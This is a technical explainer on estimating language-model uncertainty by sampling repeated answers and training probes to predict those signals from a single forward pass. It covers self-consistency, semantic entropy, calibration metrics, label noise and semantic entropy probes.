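# Distilling sampling-based uncertainty into a single forward pass

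## Sampled uncertainty and what a single pass can mean

A large language model answers fluently whether or not its answer is right. Uncertainty estimation tries to give each answer a number that shows how far a user should trust it. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the system replies "I do not know" when the number falls below a threshold. One of the better ways to get such a number is to put the same question to the model several times and measure how far the answers agree, but this means generating several answers for every query. With distillation, developers do the sampling once, in advance, and train a lightweight readout to reproduce the result from a single pass through the model. Researchers use the phrase "single pass", however, for at least four different procedures.

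### How a model samples answers

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the network processes the question and everything generated so far, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One such run is called a forward pass. A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same question leads to the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how widely the draws spread. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, while a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Two answers sampled with different random seeds can differ at any token, and because each token depends on the earlier ones, a small early difference may lead to a different final answer.

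Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give a medical example. Given the same instructions, a model sometimes correctly names the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names it as KRAS G12D. Someone would need to see several answers, say ten, to notice the inconsistency.

### What the probability of one wording hides

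The model already assigns a probability to every answer it writes, so repeated sampling may look like a detour. The difficulty is that this probability belongs to a wording. For an answer s made of the tokens s₁ to sₙ, given a question x, it is the product

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, x)

A twelve-token sentence in which every token has probability 0.8 has a probability of about 0.07, even if the model would state the same fact in every sample. Researchers often average the log-probability over the tokens instead, which removes the penalty for length. Exponentiating the average gives 0.8 in this example. Farquhar and colleagues see little theoretical justification for averaging. It also doesn't account for different wordings of the same fact.

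*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses a question about the capital of France to show how differences in wording can inflate entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Entropy is the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed, and it is zero when one outcome has all the probability. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over these three wordings is 0.94, the same as if the answers were Paris, Rome and London. Combining the two Paris wordings gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of only 0.33, so about two thirds of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing.

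Summing the probabilities of every wording of a meaning is infeasible, because the number of possible wordings grows exponentially with length. Sampling can estimate this sum from a modest set of answers, because a meaning turns up in repeated draws about as often as the total probability of its wordings, however many there are.

### Self-consistency and semantic entropy

The simplest measure of agreement takes one answer and counts how many others match it. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, define the self-consistency of an answer a to a question x as the probability that an independent response agrees with it:

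SC(x, a) = P(A′ ≡ a | x)

Here A′ is the answer in the independent response, and ≡ is the rule for when two answers count as the same. In arithmetic, the rule can be an exact match. For free text, two answers usually count as the same if each entails the other in the context of the question. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model trained on natural language inference to judge this. In a manual check of 300 generations, its accuracy was 92.7% on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a supplied passage.

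Semantic entropy uses the same matching rule, but it describes the whole spread of answers instead of the support for one of them. Sort the answers into groups c that share a meaning, and then

SE(x) = − Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x)

where the sum runs over the groups and p(c | x) is the total probability of the wordings in group c. Farquhar and colleagues also use a discrete version, which replaces p(c | x) with the share of sampled answers that fall in the group. It needs no token probabilities and performs about as well.

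Take a model that answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Seven answers say Canberra in one form of words or another, two say Sydney and one says Melbourne. The leading answer has a self-consistency of 0.7. (That is the share of all ten. If one of the Canberra answers serves as the reference and only the other nine count, as in the estimator of Zollo and colleagues, the figure is six ninths, or 0.67.) The discrete semantic entropy is

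SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Ten identical answers would give 0 nats, and ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30.

The two measures differ in ways that matter for anyone who wants to predict them. Self-consistency is specific to an answer (0.7 for Canberra, 0.2 for Sydney), whereas semantic entropy is a property of the question and stays at 0.80 whichever answer the user receives. Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are divided. If the other three answers had named three different cities, Canberra would still have a self-consistency of 0.7, but the entropy would rise to 0.94.

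Both measures can be computed without knowing the correct answer. Neither is the probability that an answer is correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample, and *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between agreement and correctness.

### Ranking answers and matching frequencies

Judging an uncertainty score requires an answer key, which is used to check two different properties. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers at that confidence. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

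A score can easily be calibrated without discriminating between correct and incorrect answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a score that assigns 0.6 to every answer of a model that is right 60% of the time. The table below compares that constant score with two others on ten invented answers, six of them correct.

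| | Constant score | Two-level score | Inflated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct answers | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Two correct answers | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.99 |
| One wrong answer | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Three wrong answers | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *ChainUQ* (2026) gives it as

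AUROC = Pr(ŝᵢ > ŝⱼ | yᵢ = 1, yⱼ = 0)

which is the probability that a random correct answer i has a higher confidence ŝ than a random wrong answer j. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. By convention a tie counts as half a win. The constant score ties on all 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and so lands on 0.5. The two-level score wins 12 pairs, ties on 10 and loses 2, which makes 17 out of 24, or 0.71.

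Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

with n(b) answers in bin b and N in all. The inflated score has a gap of 0.01 on its six correct answers and of 0.90 on its four wrong ones, hence 0.37. The choice of bins affects the result. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and Zollo and colleagues use twelve, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

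The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It mixes the two properties. A constant confidence of 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, which in the table is better than the inflated score's result, even though the inflated score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly and a constant can't separate them at all.

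That last comparison shows why discrimination deserves more attention. Relabelling 0.99 as 1 and 0.90 as 0 makes the inflated score perfectly calibrated, but no relabelling can make the constant score rank anything. AUROC depends only on order, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains, so a rescaling that preserves the order doesn't change it. Such rescaling can often correct calibration afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that adjusting a single temperature largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the inflated pattern in real models, whose confidence discriminated strongly despite a high ECE.

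The sampled signals are best compared by AUROC. Semantic entropy is not on a probability scale, and self-consistency moves in coarse steps that depend on the number of samples, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives as a reason to prefer a measure that ignores scale. Much of the benefit of sampling comes from grouping answers by meaning. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 0.790 from semantic entropy with ten samples, against 0.691 from entropy over wordings.

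An AUROC of 0.79 is good by the field's standards but still leaves much overlap between the scores of correct and wrong answers. Yona and colleagues put typical values for factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85, and simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25% of questions. At an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the error rate among the answers given to 5% means withholding 52% of the correct answers. At 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only from about 0.95. Users would therefore notice if a readout lowered AUROC by a few hundredths.

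### Four procedures under one name

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts a method as single-pass if it can produce a score from one generation or from one forward pass. These take very different amounts of computation, since a fifty-token answer requires about fifty forward passes. They also require different things of the person running them.

| Procedure | Point of reading | Access at deployment |
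|---|---|---|
| Prompt reading | After the question, before any answer | Activations |
| Answer reading | After one generated answer | Activations |
| Written confidence | In the text that follows the answer | Text only |
| Follow-up question | After the answer and one short query | Token probabilities |

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally. At each layer, the activations for a token position form a long vector called the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on hidden states without changing the model. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score. This takes almost no time compared with running the model.

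Prompt reading applies a probe or another small network to the hidden state at the last token of the question. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) tests this position, and *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu et al., 2026) builds its method on it. This is the only procedure that takes exactly one forward pass. Kadavath and colleagues developed an early related score called P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". They added an output to a model and trained the whole model to predict, from the question alone, what share of thirty sampled answers would be correct. Unlike self-consistency, that share measures correctness, so computing it requires an answer key. A single number from this position describes the question. It can indicate that answers about Australia's capital will vary, but it cannot give Canberra 0.7 and Sydney 0.2, because the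 model has not yet produced either answer.

Answer reading takes the hidden state at or near the last token of an answer the model has just written. Kossen and colleagues test this position too, and Zollo and colleagues use it to predict the self-consistency of that particular answer. This again adds little computation if the user wanted an answer anyway. A model's developer or anyone who runs downloadable weights can use both kinds of hidden-state reading, but a customer who receives only text cannot.

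That customer can use written confidence, where the prompt instructs the model to state a figure such as 80% after its answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence that models state before and after solving a problem, and finds that the later figure generally discriminates better. In mathematics, the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.500, which is chance, to 0.791, but the gains on factual recall were modest. This suggests that on problems that need working out, some of the useful information does not exist until the model has done the work. The result does not establish the same limit for prompt reading, because a hidden state may contain information that the model's stated figure does not reflect.

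Asking the model a follow-up question is a compromise between the two sorts of access. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) appends "Is the answer correct? (Yes/No)" to the finished answer and uses the probability that the next token is "Yes" as the confidence score. The model can reuse its stored computations for the question and the answer, so the follow-up adds roughly as much computation as generating ten tokens. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier asked the same kind of question with the options True and False, under the name P(True), and found the result poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples. Some versions of P(True) first show the model several of its own sampled answers, so they are not single-pass in any sense, which matters when interpreting comparisons that include them.

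Training a model to write better numerical confidence estimates requires access to its weights in order to change them, even though people who later use the model need only its text output.

### The distillation task

Developers begin with a set of questions like those the system will meet in use. For each question, they sample several answers offline and compute a signal from them, such as self-consistency or semantic entropy, which serves as the teacher. They also record what will be available at deployment, either a hidden state or the text of one answer, and train the readout, the student, to predict the signal from only this input. In use, the model answers once and the readout supplies the score without further sampling. With prompt reading, the score is available before the model answers. Phillips and colleagues compare this method to older work on ensembles, in which researchers train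 one network to reproduce the uncertainty estimates of many networks. Here, repeated answers from the same model take the place of the many networks. The developers use an answer key only at the end, to compare the readout's AUROC and ECE with those of the sampled signal on questions not used in training or tuning.

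## Choosing the sampled signal and making the labels

Before training, developers have to decide which number to compute from the sampled answers, how many answers to draw, at what temperature, and when two answers count as the same. Each decision changes the labels. Some of the resulting errors average out during training, but the readout learns others.

### Four candidate signals

Self-consistency and semantic entropy both require deciding which answers count as the same. Semantic dispersion avoids this step by using a separate model to turn each answer into an embedding, a vector that lies close to those of texts with similar meanings. The score is the average distance between pairs of answers. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) uses the reverse measure, average similarity, as a confidence score.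 The fourth candidate, the success rate, is the share of sampled answers that agree with an answer key.

| Signal | Scores | Requires | Throws away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | One answer | A matching rule | How the other answers divide |
| Semantic entropy | The question | A rule for grouping all answers | Which answer the user receives |
| Semantic dispersion | The question | An embedding model | The line between same and different facts |
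| Success rate | The question | An answer key and a matching rule | Which wrong answers the model gives |

In the example of Australia's capital, seven of ten answers said Canberra, so the leading answer's self-consistency and the success rate are both 0.7. If seven had said Sydney and two Canberra, the self-consistency would still be 0.7 but the success rate would be 0.2. The success rate is closer to what users want to know, but nobody can compute it for a live question, however many samples they draw, because there is no answer key. Developers can still train a readout to predict it using questions with known answers, as Kadavath and colleagues did with P(IK). That training cannot use the unlabelled questions that a system collects in use, whereas the other three signals need only the questions.

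Whether a signal scores an answer or a question also affects how well it ranks answers. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) compared signals on six question-answering datasets and six models, with ten samples per question. Its main measure, the prediction–rejection ratio, tracks how much average answer quality rises as one discards the most uncertain answers. The ratio is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for discarding the worst answers first. The average dissimilarity between the delivered answer and the samples, a graded relative of self-consistency, beat semantic entropy on five of the six models. Fadeeva and colleagues attribute the advantage to entropy staying the same whichever answer the system delivers. On the base version of Gemma 3 4B, dissimilarity scored 0.630 and semantic entropy 0.401, but on the instruction-tuned version the order reversed,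 at 0.206 and 0.293.

Self-consistency suits a readout that runs after the answer is generated, as long as the label describes the answer the user will see. If the system returns its greedy answer, the label should be the share of samples that match that answer, even when another answer is more common among the samples.

### When two answers count as the same

Exact matching works for option letters and integers, and for other short answers once they are converted to a standard form (canonicalisation). It fails on names. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and checked by hand every answer that string matching had marked wrong. String matching had failed to match "Hazell" with "James Hazell", and one entry in the answer key was wrong. After they corrected the marking and removed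 one disputed question, the models' accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 and from 0.88 to 0.919. Seven of the models' 26 apparent errors had been correct answers. Using exact matching to compare a model's samples with each other likewise makes the model look less consistent than it is.

Mutual entailment handles such variants better but takes more computation, since ten answers form 45 pairs and each pair must be checked in both directions. Graded similarity takes less computation when it uses embeddings, but it can miss a contradiction between two similar sentences. For instance, the two answers in Farquhar and colleagues' drug example, KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D, differ by one letter. When Fadeeva and colleagues replaced the entailment model with one trained to rate general textual similarity, the prediction–rejection ratio of their dissimilarity score on base Gemma fell from 0.630 to 0.567, although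 two of their other scores hardly changed.

### Temperature is part of the definition

Suppose the three capitals are single tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so Canberra's probability becomes 0.49 / 0.54, or about 0.91. The self-consistency label rises from 0.7 to 0.91 even though the model and the question are the same. Labels made at different temperatures therefore do not belong in one training set.

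No single temperature is best for ranking. Fadeeva and colleagues tried values from 0.7 to 1.7 on 500-question subsets, reweighting the samples to account for the change in temperature. With base Gemma on trivia questions, the ratio for dissimilarity peaked at 0.742 at a temperature of 1 and fell to 0.680 at 1.7. With Llama 3.1 8B on conversational questions about a passage, the ratio was highest (0.451) at a temperature of 0.7 and fell to 0.304 at 1.7. Very low temperatures are also a problem, because nearly all the samples agree and the labels bunch together near 1.

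### Noise that averages out and bias that does not

With n independent samples, the share that matches a given answer has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true agreement. At p = 0.7 and n = 10 this is √0.021, or about 0.14. In roughly 15% of cases the label will be 0.5 or lower, and in another 15% it will be 0.9 or higher. Three samples give a standard error of 0.26, fifty give 0.06 and a hundred give 0.05.

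Sampling noise in the labels matters less for training than it may seem. A readout that minimises squared error or cross-entropy learns the average label of questions that give it similar inputs, and sampling errors on different questions are independent, so they tend to cancel. For a fixed number of samples, it can be better to sample many questions a few times each, and Zollo and colleagues manage with two answers per question. Noise does more harm when developers threshold the score to make a binary label, as Kossen and colleagues do with entropy, because it can change the label of a question near the threshold.

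Noise in the sampled signal matters more in testing than in training. It lowers the signal's AUROC, and retained discrimination is the readout's result divided by the signal's, so a poorly sampled signal makes the readout look better than it is.

Semantic entropy estimated from ten samples is also too low on average, because the samples usually miss some of the meanings the model would eventually produce. This bias doesn't cancel across questions. *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) gives a standard remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, which adds (S − 1) / 2n to the estimate, where S is the number of groups seen and n is the number of samples. For the Australian example, with three groups in ten samples, the correction raises the estimate from 0.80 to 0.90 nats.

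McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared entropy estimates with the entropy from 100 samples, on four datasets and five models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, where each question has one correct answer, the mean squared error of the ordinary ten-sample estimate was between 0.09 and 0.68. On biomedical questions with up to fifteen reference answers, it was between 1.64 and 2.04. That is a typical error of 1.3 or more, when the highest entropy ten samples can give is 2.30.

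Their correction builds on a method from ecology for estimating how many species a survey has missed. If many groups appear only once, others have probably been missed. In the Australian example only Melbourne appears once, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The Chao–Shen estimator shrinks each group's share by the coverage and gives extra weight to groups that a sample of ten could easily have missed. This raises the entropy from 0.80 to about 1.00 nats. The version by McCabe and colleagues, which adds a second estimate of the number of groups, cut the error on the biomedical questions to between 0.69 and 0.83. It needs no further samples, so there is little reason to train on uncorrected entropy.

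### How many samples calibration needs

Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of samples affects the quality of the teacher in *Dist²ill*. They gave 10,000 mathematics problems to eight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each problem, they took the most frequent answer as the prediction and its share of the samples as the confidence. They averaged the results over 100 sampling runs. The table shows the results for four of the models, in per cent.

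| Model | Accuracy with 1, 10 and 100 samples | ECE with 1, 10 and 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 18.1, 21.5, 22.2 | 82.0, 29.3, 25.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.8, 29.9, 32.2 | 76.2, 13.8, 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.5, 39.8, 43.1 | 68.5, 9.9, 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 55.5, 65.0, 67.2 | 44.5, 5.9, 5.7 |

Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 100 raised accuracy by at most about three points for any model, but it nearly halved the ECE of Llama 3 8B and cut that of Qwen2.5 3B by almost two thirds. At 100 samples, all eight models had an ECE below 10% except Gemma 3 1B (25.1%) and Llama 3 1B (11.7%). The two Qwen3 models stopped improving at about twenty samples.

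ECE falls partly because small samples inflate confidence. With one sample, confidence is always 100%, so the ECE equals the error rate. With three samples, the leading answer has a share of at least one third, even if the model would give that answer one time in twenty. More samples remove this inflation whether or not the model's confidence helps predict which answers are correct. Good calibration at 100 samples also doesn't establish that confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy, ECE and log-likelihood in this test but not AUROC. When they trained the two Qwen3 models, they drew only three samples per problem, although those models' ECE had been above 16% with three samples.

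### Duplicate samples and beam search

When answers are short, many samples repeat earlier ones. Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten samples for each of 2,000 trivia questions and found that 30–50% were duplicates when the answer was two to four tokens long, compared with about 17% when it was eight tokens or longer. Duplicates are still informative, because more probable answers are repeated more often. But if token probabilities are available, an answer's probability can be calculated from its first copy.

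They therefore replaced sampling with beam search, which extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. It returns M distinct answers, and each counts in proportion to its probability. Because nothing is random, a second run produces the same label, whereas the sampled estimate varies from run to run with variance σ²/M, where σ² is the variance of a single sample's dissimilarity to the delivered answer. Beam search makes a different error, because it ignores every answer outside the beam. It is more accurate than sampling when

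(1 − m) δ < σ / √M

where m is the total probability of the answers in the beam and δ is the gap between the average dissimilarity inside and outside it.

Fadeeva and colleagues derive a simpler condition from this, under which beam search is sure to beat ten sampled answers if m is above 0.842. They set σ to its largest possible value, 0.5, but this makes the condition easier to satisfy, so it no longer guarantees that beam search wins. Suppose the beam covers 0.9 of the probability, every answer in it agrees with the delivered answer, and every answer outside it disagrees. Beam search is then off by 0.1, while ten samples have a smaller typical error of √(0.09 / 10), or 0.095.

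The experiments are better support for the method. Beam search improved the ratio for dissimilarity on all six models, for example from 0.505 to 0.543 on base Llama 3.1 8B, though only from 0.477 to 0.478 on base Qwen 3 8B. On trivia, its performance levelled off at about five candidates. The benefit disappeared for answers of around seven tokens or more, so beam search is an option for labelling short factual answers but is of little use for labelling long reasoning.

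### Does agreement track correctness?

Estimating agreement precisely is worthwhile only if agreement is related to correctness. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya et al., 2025) turns that assumption into three testable statements. The first is that a correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers than an incorrect one is. The second is that correct answers resemble each other more than incorrect answers do. The third, the only one that can be used without knowing which answers are correct, is that a correct answer is more similar to all the other samples than an incorrect one is.

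They tested these statements on eight datasets: three of question answering (3,610 to 9,960 questions each), two of summarisation (1,000 documents each), and three of translating questions into database queries (508 to 1,533 questions each). They generated thirty answers per question, five at each of six temperatures. The average difference had the predicted sign for every statement on every dataset. It was smaller for a model fine-tuned on database queries than for one that had only seen examples in its prompt, possibly because fine-tuning makes wrong answers more uniform.

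An average over thousands of questions may hide many exceptions. Xiao and colleagues also split the datasets into small groups of questions and tested each group separately. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the test confirmed the usable version at the 5% level in 60% of groups only once each group had about five questions. Even this somewhat overstates the evidence, since the test treats pairs of answers as independent although each answer appears in many pairs.

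*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* is less encouraging. In this audit, 53 graduate students drew 265,000 samples, fifty per question, from three sizes of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Rank correlations between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer ranged from 0.20 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.33) for the full-size model on GPQA to 0.59 (0.37 to 0.75).

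That model reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the GPQA questions, and 48% of these high-agreement answers were wrong (interval 40% to 56%). The mid-sized model had similar overall accuracy but agreed with itself less often, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. A smaller check on 48 GPQA questions found the same pattern in Claude models. Opus 4.7, the most consistent, got 36% of its high-agreement answers wrong, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6. Some of the agreement was unrelated to the subject matter, because the models avoided option D even after the options were reordered.

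Studies disagree on whether sampled signals beat scores that need only one pass. Xiao and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.80 on trivia from similarity among thirty answers, against 0.74 from average token probability. Hobelsberger and colleagues, with five samples from Llama 3.2 3B on 500 trivia questions, found 0.79 for similarity and 0.84 for the probability of the answer, but the two scores applied to different answers with different accuracy. Meyer and colleagues used only three extra samples and got 0.765 and 0.790 from agreement, against 0.956 and 0.937 from the models' written confidence. The size of that gap is unreliable because they had 99 questions and fewer than ten errors per model, and three samples allow only four possible scores. Developers therefore cannot assume that a sampled signal will beat a score from a single pass.

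### Errors that every sample repeats

The most serious weakness of agreement is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if fifteen samples at a temperature of 0.5 all match the wrong greedy answer. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. They therefore make up a larger share of a stronger model's errors.

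Tan and colleagues tested how well existing scores detect self-consistent errors by building some test sets in which every wrong answer was self-consistent and others in which none was. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The AUROC can fall below chance because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy, while some correct answers have a little.

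A self-consistent error, where the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, gets a self-consistency of 1 and an entropy of 0, just like a question the model always answers correctly. More samples would not help, since the label is already precise. A readout trained on these labels learns to be confident where the model is reliably wrong, and the more closely it reproduces the labels, the more confident it is in these errors.

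Labels based on correctness partly avoid the problem. Tan and colleagues trained probes on hidden states to predict whether an answer was right. The probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors from the dataset they were trained on, and 0.69 to 0.79 on those from the other dataset. The hidden state therefore contains some information about these errors that agreement labels don't capture. This is the strongest argument for using success rate wherever an answer key exists.

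A second model can also help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. But different models' errors are not fully independent, especially on multiple-choice tests with only three wrong options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the 15 GPQA questions they both got wrong, about twice the rate expected by chance.

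### A pilot before training

A few hundred labelled questions are enough to test whether a signal is worth copying. A developer can take 200 questions typical of the intended use and, for each one, record the answer the system would deliver, sample twenty more at the chosen temperature, and check by hand every answer that the matching rule marks wrong. Questions whose samples disagree widely or fail to parse should stay in the set, because filtering them out removes the low-confidence labels.

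The next step is to compare the AUROC of the sampled signal with that of scores available from a single answer, such as average token probability and written confidence. If 60 of the 200 answers are wrong, an AUROC of 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a small difference between two scores could be noise. Resampling the same questions for both scores gives an interval for the difference. If a single-answer score does as well as the sampled signal, distillation adds nothing.

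The twenty samples can also be used to measure how noisy the labels are. Splitting them into two sets of ten gives two scores per question, which can be correlated across questions. The square root of that correlation is the highest correlation any readout could have with ten-sample labels. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a readout that reaches 0.75 has little room to improve.

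The final check is to count how many of the wrong answers every sample supported. Meyer and colleagues found four of nine for one model and two of eight for the other. If the share is that high, it is better to switch to success-rate labels or add a second model before spending anything on a larger training set.

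## Training a probe to predict semantic entropy

Researchers trained readouts on success rates before they trained any on semantic entropy. To train P(IK), their score for whether a model knows the answer to a question, Kadavath and colleagues sampled thirty answers to each question. For each correct answer, they added a copy of the question to the training set with the label "I know", and for each incorrect answer, a copy with the label "I don't know". The model thus learns to predict a probability from yes-or-no labels, such as 20/30 for a question with 20 correct answers.

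They trained one version of a 52-billion-parameter model on trivia questions only and another on four kinds of task. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions the model usually answers correctly from the rest.

| Test task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
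| School mathematics (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Transfer from trivia was uneven. Broader training helped even on school mathematics, which neither version had seen in training. Calibration transferred less well than ranking. On arithmetic, the trivia-only version had a high AUROC but a Brier score of 0.194, compared with 0.042 for the version trained on arithmetic.

P(IK) might measure what a model knows, or only how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only B answered correctly. Model B's averages on the same two sets, in the same order, were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model's average was higher on the questions that it alone answered correctly, but the gap would have been much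 wider if P(IK) fully captured a model's own knowledge.

### Building a semantic entropy probe

Unlike P(IK), the semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues need neither an answer key nor fine-tuning. The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate one greedy answer to each question and save the hidden states at the last token of the question and the last token of the answer.
2. Sample ten more answers at a temperature of 1.
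3. Group the ten answers by mutual entailment and calculate the discrete semantic entropy from the group shares.
4. Choose a threshold and label each question as high or low entropy.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden state, separately for each layer and token position.

For the fourth step, Kossen and colleagues borrowed a rule from regression trees. A candidate threshold γ splits the questions into a low group with mean entropy m(low) and a high group with mean entropy m(high). The chosen threshold minimises the total squared distance from these means:

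γ* = arg min { Σ(low) [SEⱼ − m(low)]² + Σ(high) [SEⱼ − m(high)]² }

The first sum runs over questions with SEⱼ < γ and the second over the others. Suppose five questions have entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.80, 1.61 and 2.03 nats. A threshold between 0.33 and 0.80 gives a total of 0.83, and one between 0.80 and 1.61 gives 0.41, the lowest of any split. The question about Australia's capital, which has an entropy of 0.80, would therefore count as low.

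The probe itself is

Pr(high entropy | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the hidden state and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Kossen and colleagues used about 2,000 questions for short answers and 1,000 for answers of a full sentence. For their summary results they joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers. In Llama 2 7B that makes 20,480 inputs, about ten times the number of training questions, so the fit depends on a penalty that keeps the weights small.

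A binary label discards information, since entropies of 0.9 and 2.3 may both count as high. Kossen and colleagues chose it partly so they could compare their probes directly with probes that predict correctness, which is also binary. The exact threshold mattered little, though splitting at the median did slightly worse. In early tests, soft labels, which turn the entropy into a graded probability, brought no improvement. For sentence-length answers from Llama 2 70B, dropping training questions between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy helped slightly by separating the high and low groups more clearly.

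### How well the probe predicts entropy

Kossen and colleagues tested the probes on three general question-answering datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ Open) and the biomedical dataset BioASQ. For short answers, the probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model, dataset and layer. These figures measure how well the probes reproduce the binary label, and detecting wrong answers is harder. The probes did only slightly worse when they read the hidden state before the model had generated anything, so by the end of the question the hidden state already contains much of the information about whether answers will vary. Later layers worked best for short answers. For longer answers, the best layer was more often in the middle of the network, possibly because the last layers mostly encode the next word.

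To check that the probe tracked the model's uncertainty, they added to each TriviaQA question a passage that made the answer easy to find. The accuracy of Llama 2 7B rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. (The prompts must have differed from those of the main experiments, where the same model scored 64.8% on this dataset.) The probe's training data contained no such passages, but its predicted probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell.

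The questions had not changed, so the probe cannot have been relying only on their topic or wording. But all the added passages were relevant, so it could still have been reacting to the presence of any passage. In a similar test with a better control, Kadavath and colleagues had found that P(IK) rose when they added useful hints to mathematics problems and fell when the hints belonged to other problems, although incorrect hints also raised it somewhat.

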